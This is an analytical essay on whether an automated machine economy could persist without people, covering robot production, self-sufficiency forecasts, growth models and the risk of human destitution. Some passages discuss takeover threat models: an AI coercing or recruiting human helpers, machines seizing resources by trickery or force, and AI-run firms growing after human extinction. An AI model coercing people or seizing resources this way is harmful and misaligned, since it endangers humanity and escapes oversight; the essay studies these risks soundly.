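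A much larger robot industry would at first need more people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. They leave the effect of robots building robots for later analysis, because they think it would matter only once a great many capable robots were already at work.

### When could AI systems do without people?

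Cotra's January 2026 milestone, a *self-sufficient AI population*, combines all these requirements. It is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supplies, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. This is the most demanding grade of persistence because it requires growth as well as repair. The systems might at first fit in extra copies by shrinking their software, but they would eventually need new mines, chip factories and power stations.

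The milestone depends on what AI systems are actually running as well as on what they could run. An AI that was able to maintain the power grid would not be self-sufficient if people had never given it the robots to do so. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work, and thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay them by a couple of years at most. She also expects a period when a few people still do odd jobs along the production chain and nobody is sure whether the machines could manage without them.

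In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed measuring progress by how far an industry's output would fall if all the people were removed. In every major sector today it would fall by 100%, because even very good machines still need people to run them. Such sectors depend on *essential labour*, human work without which output is zero. Cotra says that AI reaches "adequacy" in a sector when the fall is even slightly less than 100%. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would do more harm than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

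To outlast humanity, AI would need adequacy across the whole chain that produces and powers it. Cotra thinks AI is very close to adequacy in AI research and could go from there to supremacy in that field in about three years. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. Reaching adequacy in production would then mainly require building enough robots and deploying them in enough places.

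Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In a 2026 debate with her in Asterisk magazine, Lee put the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

**Hands.** Lee objects partly that robot hands lack the many touch sensors of human hands. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the reply that robots could compensate with other sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for imperfect cameras. There is also some evidence that good hands matter less than Lee supposes. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that amputees farm and weld with two rigid hooks on a cable. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned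 the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Lee's argument about repair is the stronger part of his case. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. His test is commercial, and an economy could use more expensive robots if they had no human workers to compete with, but not if each repair took more hours of work than a robot ran between breakdowns. If a typical repair took three workers three eight-hour days, robots with the same skill would have to run for more than 72 hours between breakdowns to keep one another working, and for much longer to get anything else done.

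Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest it could be faster. They conclude that if demand for robots soared at the end of 2027, companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million about six to eight years after the surge began. But nobody knows when robots will be useful enough to set off such a surge. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, though mostly because laboratories and marketing departments have been buying them.

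**The last 1% of tasks.** The work that Lee expects robots to leave for people is spread all over the world. If a vital material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots could do this work. She compares physical work to mental work, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, and then language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

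Cotra gives two reasons why chip engineers' unwritten knowledge might not stop an AI from making chips. Companies will have trained AI systems on the engineers' work because automating that work is profitable, and more capable systems could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Experiments in a chip factory are slow, though. If a mistake showed up only in finished wafers, each attempt would take three months and 20 in a row would take five years, while the existing chips wore out. The argument therefore depends on the first reason, which requires companies to train the AI while the engineers are still there.

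**Profit.** Cotra expects commercial pressure from AI companies, which want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but isn't sure that a lack of workers is the limit. He suspects that the routine tasks are already automated and that factories are short of rare expertise instead. Collier also suggested, as a problem for Cotra's side, that there may be little money in automating production of the thousands of minor components further up the chain. A machine economy would need those as much as it needed chips.

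Lee and Cotra would both change their minds if the evidence changed. Lee will watch how many humanoids are made, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. If robotics advances quickly but companies still make few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra would like to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids are being made, and would move her forecast later if automation stopped spreading along the production chain.

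### How many people would still be needed?

Cotra thinks milestones short of full self-sufficiency may matter more for policy. She estimates that AI systems need tens of millions of people today, and would like to know when that number will fall to a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She suggested in the debate that millions of robots might one day need only thousands of human helpers, but Lee thought that number was far too low.

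The number of people the machines needed would also determine how large a population collapse they could survive. If they needed a million people, it would be enough for one person in 8,000 to survive. If they needed 10,000, it would be one in 800,000, and if they needed 1,000, one in eight million. The survivors would still have to be in the right places and willing to do the work. Cotra worries that an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of helpers could find them among people it had coerced or who sided with it.

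*The Emergence of Survivable Artificial Intelligence in the Physical World* (Yamakawa, 2023) is an earlier attempt to list what such an AI would need, and is now mainly of historical interest. Yamakawa identified 21 technical hurdles in six areas and concluded that an AI might take more than 100 years to solve the hardware problems alone, but much less with human help. His difficulty estimates came from ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2021, and he called them provisional.

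### Could machines take a shortcut?

#### Scavenging

People would leave behind solar panels that can last 25 to 30 years and well over a billion vehicles full of motors, batteries and chips. People in online discussions have suggested that a single robot, controlled by an AI on a solar-powered server, could build a second robot from car parts. Those two could build two more, and the number of robots could keep doubling.

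The main objection to self-copying robots is that the copies would be worse than the original and would build still worse copies. Suppose the original builds two working robots before it wears out, and each generation builds 20% fewer per robot than the one before. Robots in the second generation build 1.6 each, the third 1.28, the fourth 1.02 and the fifth 0.82, so the population starts to shrink with the fifth. Starting with a thousand factory-made robots would be much safer than starting with one. Even then, the robots would have to learn to make chips before the existing supply ran out.

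Reusing old buildings and machinery would not speed up the building of new industry much either. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* modeled an American economy that could dismantle existing capital and reuse the components. Energy output first doubled only a few months sooner, at most. This was partly because people were still using most of the capital, which would no longer be true if they had died. But much of the capital that industry didn't need was housing, which would still be poorly suited to industrial use.

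#### A smaller, simpler industrial base

Today's supply chains are complicated partly because people designed them to produce cheaply at enormous scale. Machines operating without people could use slower and clumsier methods. For example, they could replace copper with aluminium, which would make motors about 30% larger and heavier. They could also print chips with electron beams, which draw patterns directly. This takes far longer than using ASML's machines but needs much simpler equipment.

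*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) estimates how much equipment would have to land on the Moon to start an industry that could sustain and expand itself. It finds that most of the necessary advances are in robotics and 3D printing.

Using simpler parts can increase what the rest of the system must supply. If an older type of chip used 100 times as much energy per calculation, work that now takes a 100-megawatt data centre would need 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors supply. The machine economy would then have to build and maintain those power stations. Nobody has shown that a simplified system could produce everything it needs, and it would have to be running before the old one failed.

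#### Machines that resemble living things

Bacteria already build complete copies of themselves from common elements, as the NASA team wanted its factory to do, and some take less than an hour. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation might eventually run on microscopic machines of this kind, and that very capable AI might invent them before conventional robots were good enough. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* proposes breeding something like fruit flies, which can double their mass every one to three days, and merging them into large biological robots that would build ordinary mines and factories.

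Living things show that small, fully closed systems are possible, but no engineer knows how to make one that can dig a mine or run an AI model. Lee thinks making one might take a new kind of technology and several decades. Machines built from living tissue would lose much of the advantage machines have over people, because they would need food and water, and heat, poisons and disease could kill them.

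*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could do without nanotech but would still need a robotic industry that ran without people. The post names chip factories as the main difficulty in building that industry.

### How fast could such a system grow?

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and added the cost of the robots and computers that would replace workers. He then calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The method comes partly from von Neumann's work on the mathematics of growing economies.

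With present-day methods and factories working at emergency rates, Binder's continuous growth rate for output is 0.59 a year after allowing for poorer ores and construction delays. At that rate, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.2 years.

| What doubles | Main assumptions | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| An economy already geared to growth | Today's methods, factories at emergency rates | 1.2 years |
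| The same | Today's methods, factories running every hour of the week | 9 months |
| The same | Redesigned production methods | 4 to 8 months |
| Energy output, starting from the present US economy | Half of output reinvested, half-year construction delays | 4.3 years |

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives the estimate for redesigned methods, and Part 2 gives the one for energy. Energy grows slowly at first because the American economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. The second doubling of energy would take only another 2.3 years.

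These rates are much higher than today's because today extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them. Binder thinks that minerals alone would not prevent the expansion, but copper would become a problem. In an economy ten times the present size, miners would be working ore of about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the metal is bound in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Builders would therefore have to switch to aluminium wherever they could.

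The model can't be evidence for closure because it assumes it. It leaves out trade and treats each industry as able to make anything in its category. The United States imports its most advanced lithography machines from the Netherlands, but in the model American industry just produces more machinery. When readers of Part 1 suggested that chip making would be the bottleneck, Binder replied that chips were too small a share of the total to matter much. He conceded, though, that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his larger sectors. The lack of a single product could stop an actual machine economy even if it hardly affected a calculation in dollars.

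Binder also argues that if people were still needed for one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is a good reason to expect fast growth while people are alive, but if they died, nobody would be left to do the remaining task, and the other 19 would stop too.

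## Does an economy need people, as workers or as buyers?

Binder's point about the one task in 20 that still needs people illustrates a general problem. To estimate how much an economy would lose if its workers died, economists use a *production function*, a rule that gives the output from any combination of inputs such as labour and machinery. The estimate depends mainly on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily machines can replace people. If wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of machinery, and firms respond by using 5% more machinery per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is about 2.

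### How much output would disappear with the workers?

One common production function is

Y = [0.4 × Kʳ + 0.6 × Lʳ]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

*Y* is output, *K* is machinery and other capital, *L* is labour and σ is the elasticity. *Y*, *K* and *L* all start at 1. The weight on labour, 0.6, roughly matches workers' share of income. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function.

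Suppose 90% of workers die and every machine survives. If the elasticity is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and output falls to 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 0.1), or 16% of its old level. The table gives the remaining output in this and other cases.

| Elasticity | Half of workers die | 90% die | 99% die | All die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 16% | 2% | 0 |
| 1 | 66% | 25% | 6% | 0 |
| 2 | 68% | 35% | 21% | 16% |

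The elasticity of substitution between workers and machines makes little difference to output if half the workers die, but a great deal if they all do. With no workers, output falls to zero if the elasticity is 1 or below, but machines still produce something if it is above 1.

Most estimates for whole economies are below 1, though some are higher. They come from ordinary changes in wages and investment, so they are weak evidence about an economy with no workers. The formula also overstates output, because it keeps *K* unchanged even as the mechanics who maintain the machines die. With today's equipment, every entry in the last column should be zero.

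The result is different if machines can do every job. Suppose they already do nine-tenths of all work. *L* then stands for human and machine work combined, and it falls only from 1 to 0.9 if everyone dies. Output falls to 94% of its old level for all three elasticities.

Now suppose that machines do nine-tenths of the *tasks*, and only people can do the rest. Both economies could be described as 90% automated, but with an elasticity of 0.5, they respond to a population collapse very differently.

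| | 90% of people die | 99% die | All die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every job, and do nine-tenths of the work | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Machines do nine-tenths of the tasks, and only people can do the others | 53% | 9% | 0 |

An economy could outlast its workers only if machines could do every essential task. The share of work that machines do is therefore a poor guide to whether it would survive without them. An economy could go from 90% automated to 99% and still produce nothing without people, then become almost independent of them once machines could do the last essential task.

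In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. In their model of production, machines and people are interchangeable in tasks below a level of difficulty that rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it.

Whether machines ever take over all work depends on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they don't, some tasks will always be left for people. But a brain has finite computing power, so one would expect a limit, which machines would eventually reach. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, both taken from the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Their model can't be used to determine which scenario is right.

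Society might reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, even if machines could do them. Such jobs could keep people employed, but they would not make people essential to keeping the economy running. If everyone died, no one would be left who needed a priest or a judge, and power stations could run without them.

The choice of production function can hide this problem. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If machines did nine-tenths of the tasks in this model and only one worker in a billion survived, three or four people would be doing all the remaining work on Earth, yet output would still be 13% of its old level. The function suits the paper's subject, automation while nearly everyone is alive, but it is not a reliable guide to what would happen near extinction.

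The economist Phil Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nothing has yet been completely automated. About half of the value of American computers and electronics comes from labour, counting the supply chain back to the machines that made the parts, and that share has been very stable. The share measures what people are paid and doesn't show whether they could be replaced, but it makes it hard to argue that the industry is already close to running without workers.

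People might also stop being needed for a task before any machine can do it the way people do. Patel suggested that future production lines could run on AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read. Trammell agreed that a person doing the last tenth of a job might then slow down or spoil the other nine-tenths. Firms would have a reason to redesign the product so it no longer needed the person's step.

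In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work that is not worth automating. Output then becomes the sum of what computing and labour each contribute. If the people died, labour's contribution would disappear and the rest would keep growing. Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, so his result describes what would follow from full automation and is not evidence that it will happen.

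A common reply is that people will always have useful work to do. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, gives the standard argument from comparative advantage. Suppose an AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. In an hour, it could do either 10 human hours of care or 100 human hours of coding, so it makes sense to leave care to people. This is a good argument that people could still be worth employing while they are alive, but it does not show that production would stop without them, or that such jobs would pay enough to live on.

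### What happens to output when populations shrink?

No economy has kept producing after everyone had died, but populations have fallen sharply. The Black Death is the best-known example. England had about 4.8 million people when the plague arrived in 1348 and about 2.1 million in 1400. Economic historians estimate that total output fell by about 40% over that time, while income per head rose by about 40%. The survivors had more land and tools each, and they could abandon the worst fields.

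With an elasticity of 1, the production function above gives almost exactly these figures. The match is partly luck, since much else changed in 50 years. Elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would give falls of 44% and 37%, and medieval estimates are too rough to show which elasticity is right. So we can't tell from the plague whether output would fall to zero in a more complete collapse.

Income per head did not rise everywhere, either. In Spain, where land was already plentiful, it fell, apparently because the remaining population was too thin to support the old trade networks. Spain may be the better comparison for modern industry. An English peasant could work a dead neighbour's field with the same plough, but the surviving engineers at one chip factory could not simply start running a second one.

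A slow decline in population gives firms time to replace workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose workforces were ageing faster, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, adopted more industrial robots. Ageing accounted for more than a third of the differences between countries in robot adoption. A long fall in births could therefore help bring about a machine economy. But the robots took over particular factory jobs, and people still designed and repaired the robots.

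A shrinking population could also slow the discovery of new ideas. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) starts from models in which growth comes from people inventing things. If the population declines for good, fewer people have ideas each year. Knowledge and living standards then stop rising while the population gradually disappears, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet result.

An equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes it possible to see how strong the effect might be:

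growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

*S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 70%. Doubling the level of technology makes further progress about five times slower, because the easier discoveries have already been made. Suppose technology now improves by 1% a year, and the number of researchers begins to fall by 1% a year. Adding up all future progress gives a final level of

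(1 + 2.4 ÷ 0.75)^(1/2.4) ≈ 1.8

times today's. Technology would never become even twice as good as it is now.

Other models are less pessimistic. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), productivity and output can outpace the fall in population if research is effective enough. Jones's Empty Planet result is mainly a problem for growth, since existing knowledge isn't lost in his model. A machine economy that only had to repair itself could keep using the methods it had, though it would eventually need new ones to deal with poorer ores and other changes in its surroundings.

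It also depends on the assumption that only people have ideas. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that in models of this kind, long-run growth is proportional to population growth, which human biology limits. If AI systems do research, *S* also includes them, and factories can make more of them much faster than people can raise children. The number of researchers could then rise while the population fell.

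*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the equation to estimate how far technology would advance in the decade after AI research effort overtook human research effort. Assuming a rate of AI growth that it calls conservative, technology would reach about 50 times its starting level, which is equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. But it warns that extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. It suggests that AI systems might at first direct people to run more experiments in parallel, and later use robots. If people died before the robots were ready, the AI systems could still develop ideas but would have no one to test them.

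### Korinek's economy of people and machines

Economists usually count a worker's food as consumption, which is the purpose of production, but a robot's electricity as only a cost. In Korinek's 2018 model, people and machines both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply services in return. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same."

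In the version that Korinek presented in September 2018, output is

Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

*Lʰ* and *Lᵐ* are the amounts of human and machine labour, and *Aʰ* and *Aᵐ* are their productivities. *T* stands for resources in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and *F* is the production function. Everything the economy produces goes to people or machines. Each group grows in number if it receives more than it needs for upkeep and shrinks if it receives less.

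The *absorption frontier* is the set of all combinations of people and machines that the economy could support indefinitely. In a simple example based on the equations in his January version, land is fixed, so output is only the square root of the total work done. A person does one unit of work and a machine does four, and each needs one unit of output for upkeep.

| | People | Machines | Total work | Output |
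|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| As many people as possible | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| As many people as before, with machines | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| No people | 0 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

In every row, output is exactly enough to maintain its people and machines. Up to a point, adding machines can support a larger population, because each machine produces more than it uses. Beyond that point, extra machines replace people, but total output keeps rising and is highest when no people are left.

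If a machine did only one unit of work, the number of people and machines together could never exceed 1, and every machine would displace a person. In this example, machines help people only if they do more than two units of work for each unit of upkeep.

Where the economy ends up on the frontier depends on who controls its resources. At the point with the most people, people own all the land and machines receive only their upkeep. Machines could gain a larger share within a market by being more productive or saving more patiently, or outside it by trickery or force. Korinek's example of a gain outside the market is a computer virus, which absorbs resources that no one agreed to supply.

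Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". In the January version, he expects long-run growth in machine productivity to drive the human population towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that machines have no property rights, so people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep. The second is that machines have no use for the land and other fixed resources that people need. The third is that human labour is essential for something machines cannot do without.

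The last condition is again essential labour, which the January example excludes by adding human and machine work together. The model assumes that machines can do everything people do, including making more machines, so it can't be evidence that a factory could run without workers. It does show that if machines could do the work, the economy would not stop for lack of human consumers. Korinek explicitly calls it a fallacy that people are needed to provide demand.

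### Who would buy the output?

Many people find it hard to accept that an economy could do without human buyers. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, a column on the Senate office website of US Senator Bernie Sanders, asks where demand for AI will come from when most people can't afford it. The worry is that companies that automate would lay off the workers who buy their products, and then go out of business.

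But companies also buy from one another. Suppose the only companies left are a power company, a mine and a factory, all automated. The table gives their sales for a year in millions of dollars. The factory makes machines and keeps $40 million worth for itself.

| Seller | To the power company | To the mine | To the factory | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 0 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
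| Mine | 20 | 0 | 70 | 90 |
| Factory | 60 | 60 | 40 | 160 |
| Total purchases | 80 | 90 | 160 | 330 |

Each company sells exactly as much as it buys, so the same money can circulate every year without any consumers. In practice, three companies could not make everything they needed, which is the problem of closure, but adding more companies would not create a need for human customers.

Leaving out government and foreign trade, total spending in national accounts is consumption plus investment. A company that buys a robot adds to demand just as a family that buys a car does. Output can therefore stay the same when consumption falls, if investment rises by the same amount. In a pure machine economy, investment would be the only kind of final spending.

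#### A slump along the way

Even if a machine economy could eventually do without consumers, today's economy, which depends on them, might collapse during the transition. Imas illustrates this danger in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Everyone lives on fish and coconuts, and each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing and the harvest, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

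Imas also gives a numerical version. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn, and owners spend 20 cents. When workers receive 60% of all income, average spending from each extra dollar is 62 cents. Households also buy 38 units of goods whatever their income, so output settles at 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. Automation then cuts the workers' share to 5%, and the average falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise the fixed purchases only to 40 units, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

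Imas adds investment in a second calculation, where it starts at 15% of output. Investment would have to rise to more than 50% to keep output at 100. Lower interest rates would encourage firms to borrow and invest, but central banks can't cut rates far below zero. If firms still saw too few profitable opportunities with rates that low, output would fall to about 37 and the stock of machinery would shrink.

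Imas considers it unrealistic to invest more than half of output unless there are many more things that are profitable to build. Investment on that scale would be quite normal in a machine economy. Binder's calculations assume that an automated economy reinvests either half or all of its output. The spending that would prevent the slump would also build the machine economy's mines, power stations and robot factories.

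Imas's answer to the question in his title is "Probably not." For the answer to be yes, labour's share of income would have to fall very far, the owners would have to run out of things to want and leave their savings uninvested, and governments would have to do nothing about it. In the interview, Patel found it especially hard to believe that people would invent human-level AI and then not want to build data centres to run it. Imas stresses that his answer concerns output, and that people who lost their income could be much worse off even if the economy grew.

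Fornaro and Wolf take the danger more seriously. In their model, each firm automates to cut its own costs and ignores the effect on other firms' customers. If the government and central bank do nothing, the result can be a slump in which productivity rises but output falls. If the central bank keeps everyone employed by lowering interest rates, the same technology produces a boom, led at first by investment. This may raise inflation at the start, and interest rates may later reach their lower limit, so Fornaro and Wolf also recommend employment subsidies. They say that policy may decide which outcome occurs, and they do not predict a slump.

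Automation might also shrink an economy more gradually, over generations. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which falling wages leave young people with less to save. Investment then falls, and later generations inherit less machinery. This result assumes that the savings come from workers. If automated companies reinvested their profits, machinery could accumulate without workers' savings.

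#### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is a fictional memo dated June 2028, when AI has replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, companies that lose sales buy more AI to save money, and the AI replaces more workers. The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in national accounts but never circulates through the rest of the economy, and notes that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods. Citrini presented this as a scenario, not a prediction, but shares fell in the days after it appeared in February 2026, and several economists wrote replies.

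Albrecht objects that Ghost GDP is impossible, since every dollar of output is by definition somebody's income. If data centres do the work of office staff, the data centres' owners receive the money and either spend or save it, and the savings finance investment. He adds that the scenario needs consumption to collapse and investment to boom at the same time, and that Citrini never reconciles the two.

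Albrecht is right that total output can't rise while every kind of spending falls. But consumption can collapse while investment booms, and that is how a machine economy would grow. In Citrini's story, chip makers and data-centre builders go on setting records while households cut back. Total output holds up if the extra investment makes up for the lost consumption. Albrecht's argument counts against the recession in Citrini's story, but it doesn't rule out an economy where output stays high and most people can buy very little of it.

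Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) also answers no. It relies on Say's law, the principle that producing goods creates the income to buy them, and says this holds whether or not the distribution of income seems fair. It also argues that prices would have to be low enough for most people to buy plenty, because otherwise the owners of AI would have no revenue. This assumes that the revenue comes from the public, but in the table of three companies, all of it comes from other companies.

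Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports the trading firm's reply to Citrini's scenario. The firm argued that the scenario works only if wages collapse and the owners of capital spend none of their income, which has never happened. It also argued that the price of computing would limit automation. Replacing office workers everywhere would take far more computing power than companies use now, so the price would rise and people would remain cheaper for some tasks. This might slow automation, but only until manufacturers had built enough chips and power stations.

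Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, could not think of any case where a technology that disrupted an industry had caused a general economic crisis. Streaming, for example, put video rental shops out of business within a few years, and customers spent the money they saved on other things. He thought AI could cause a recession only if the people and firms it harmed were deeply in debt and had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence for that, although Citrini's story includes mass defaults on mortgages and corporate loans.

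The economists have the stronger argument. A slump is possible, particularly if automation is sudden and governments respond badly, but it need not be permanent. None of the replies shows that an economy needs many human consumers, and several rely on the opposite claim, that investment can replace consumption.

#### Would anyone go on investing for ever?

People usually invest because they expect to sell something later. Albrecht quotes another economist, Steinberg, who says investing in AI makes sense only if somebody has the income to buy what it produces. Scott Alexander raised much the same objection to his ascended economy. If this objection is right, the owners of a machine economy would stop buying new machines once the consumers were gone.

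Some owners seem to want wealth for its own sake, though. Fornaro and Wolf assume that rich people enjoy holding wealth as well as spending it, and they cite research finding that this fits the saving of the richest 1% of Americans well. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could take his fortune out of Meta and spend it but prefers to let the company build more data centres. Trammell argues that people who never feel they have enough capital will save more than everyone else and so, in the long run, own most of the capital. A few such owners could keep a machine economy supplied with orders through a welfare collapse.

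After human extinction, companies would have no owners, and their AI systems would have to go on placing orders themselves. Patel thinks competition could favour AI-run companies that put growth first, much as evolution favours organisms that reproduce. Such companies would not need a human motive to keep buying steel, and companies that spent their income on anything other than growth would gradually become a smaller part of the economy. Imas sees no reason why an AI with wants of its own would prefer to deal with people.

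### Is production for nobody an economy?

One might object that a machine economy without people would not be an economy. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production". On that view, a planet of machines that mine ore to make more machines has no more of an economy than a forest, which also takes in energy, recycles materials and grows without having customers.

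National accounting gives this objection some support. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts new machines as output even if they only replace worn-out ones. In the example of the three companies, GDP is $160 million, the value of the machines the factory makes. If all of them replace old machines, *net* product, which is GDP minus wear and tear, is zero. The system has not grown over the year, and it has produced nothing for anyone to consume.

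If the machines could make their own parts and find their own faults, they would keep running whether or not anyone called them an economy. If an economy is defined as a system that serves people, then no economy could outlast humanity, but that definition would not protect anybody.

Smith's objection matters more to whether anything of value would survive. Korinek's machines are "for" themselves only in the sense that their behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal, and he notes that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness. If AI systems had no experiences, a machine economy would benefit nobody after human extinction. If they could be well or badly off, production might serve them, and Smith's objection would fail. The objection is weaker still after a welfare collapse, because the machines would probably keep serving the few people who owned them.

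The economic questions differ depending on whether a machine economy has many AI systems or only one. If many AI systems owned different machines and traded with one another, they would need ways to enforce contracts and settle disputes, which courts and governments now provide. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) treats the institutions that such markets would require as an open question. If a single AI system directed all the machines, there would be no trade and no need for money, just as the departments of a factory don't have to find customers for the parts they pass to one another. Such an economy would not need buyers, but its machines would still have to do every task that people now do for them.

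## Could people become destitute while output keeps rising?

If an economy no longer needed them as workers or buyers, people would have to get food, heat and medicine without earning them. Kulveit and colleagues call the worst version *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. This could happen while the air, soil and water were still fit for people, because most people rely on buying what they need or on a government that provides it.

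Full automation, in which machines can do every job, could weaken each of the social conditions that people rely on.

| What people need | What keeps it in place now | How full automation could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Employers need workers | Firms stop hiring, or pay no more than a machine would cost |
| Affordable food and energy | Farms and power companies want household customers | Owners of machines pay more for the same land and power |
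| Health care | Patients, employers and governments pay, partly to keep people working | Illness no longer costs employers any output |
| Public services | Taxes, mostly on pay and on what people buy with it | Revenue falls unless governments tax something else |
| Law and order | People staff the police and courts, and most people obey the law willingly | Machines can guard property without protecting anyone else |

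Health care and public services depend heavily on wages. More than 150 million Americans get health insurance through an employer. In rich countries, taxes on personal incomes and payrolls bring in about half of all tax revenue, and taxes on company profits only about an eighth. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says the whole tax system is based on the assumption that people have labour income. If wages were lost, governments could keep hospitals open by taxing the owners of machines instead, but they would have to pass the new taxes before revenue from the old ones ran out.

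### How could machines price people out?

The first mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe is competition for scarce resources. If a data centre can earn more from a kilowatt-hour than a family can pay for it, the power company will sell to the data centre. The same goes for land and raw materials. The economy then produces more, while necessities become harder to afford.

Suppose all households in an economy are alike. Automation makes manufactured goods much cheaper, but automated firms bid up the price of food and energy.

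| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Household's pay | 30 | 27 |
| Price of a unit of food and energy | 1 | 2 |
| Price of a unit of machine-made goods | 1 | 0.25 |
| Food and energy the household buys | 15 units | 12 units |
| Machine-made goods the household buys | 15 units | 12 units |
| Machine-made goods that automated firms buy | 10 units | 60 units |
| Total output at the old prices | 40 | 84 |
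| Total output at the new prices | 36.25 | 42 |

The household's old shopping would now cost 33.75, so its pay of 27 is worth 20% less than before. Total output has risen by 110% at the old prices and 16% at the new ones, so statisticians would report growth either way. Even if machine-made goods were free, the household could afford only 13.5 units of food and energy, fewer than it used to buy. If it needs ten units to stay fed and warm, it becomes destitute once the price per unit passes 2.7.

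People have starved because they could not afford the food that was available. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people. The economist Amartya Sen estimated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below its recent average and was higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages had not kept pace. Some historians think the harvest was worse than Sen believed, but few doubt that many people died because they could no longer afford food.

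The second mechanism is that suppliers stop maintaining things that only people need. Services with large fixed costs are especially at risk. Suppose a town's water pipes cost $6 million a year to maintain, and 10,000 households pay $600 each. If 3,000 of them can no longer pay, the others have to pay $857 each. If that drives out another 2,000, the remaining 5,000 have to pay $1,200 each, and the company may do better to close the network.

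Between 1950 and 2013, American output grew roughly sevenfold while Detroit came close to destitution. The city's population fell from 1.85 million to about 700,000, and it went bankrupt in 2013. By then, about 40% of its street lights didn't work, and the police took nearly an hour on average to answer a call. Detroit recovered partly because the state and private donors, whose incomes didn't depend on the city, paid to help it.

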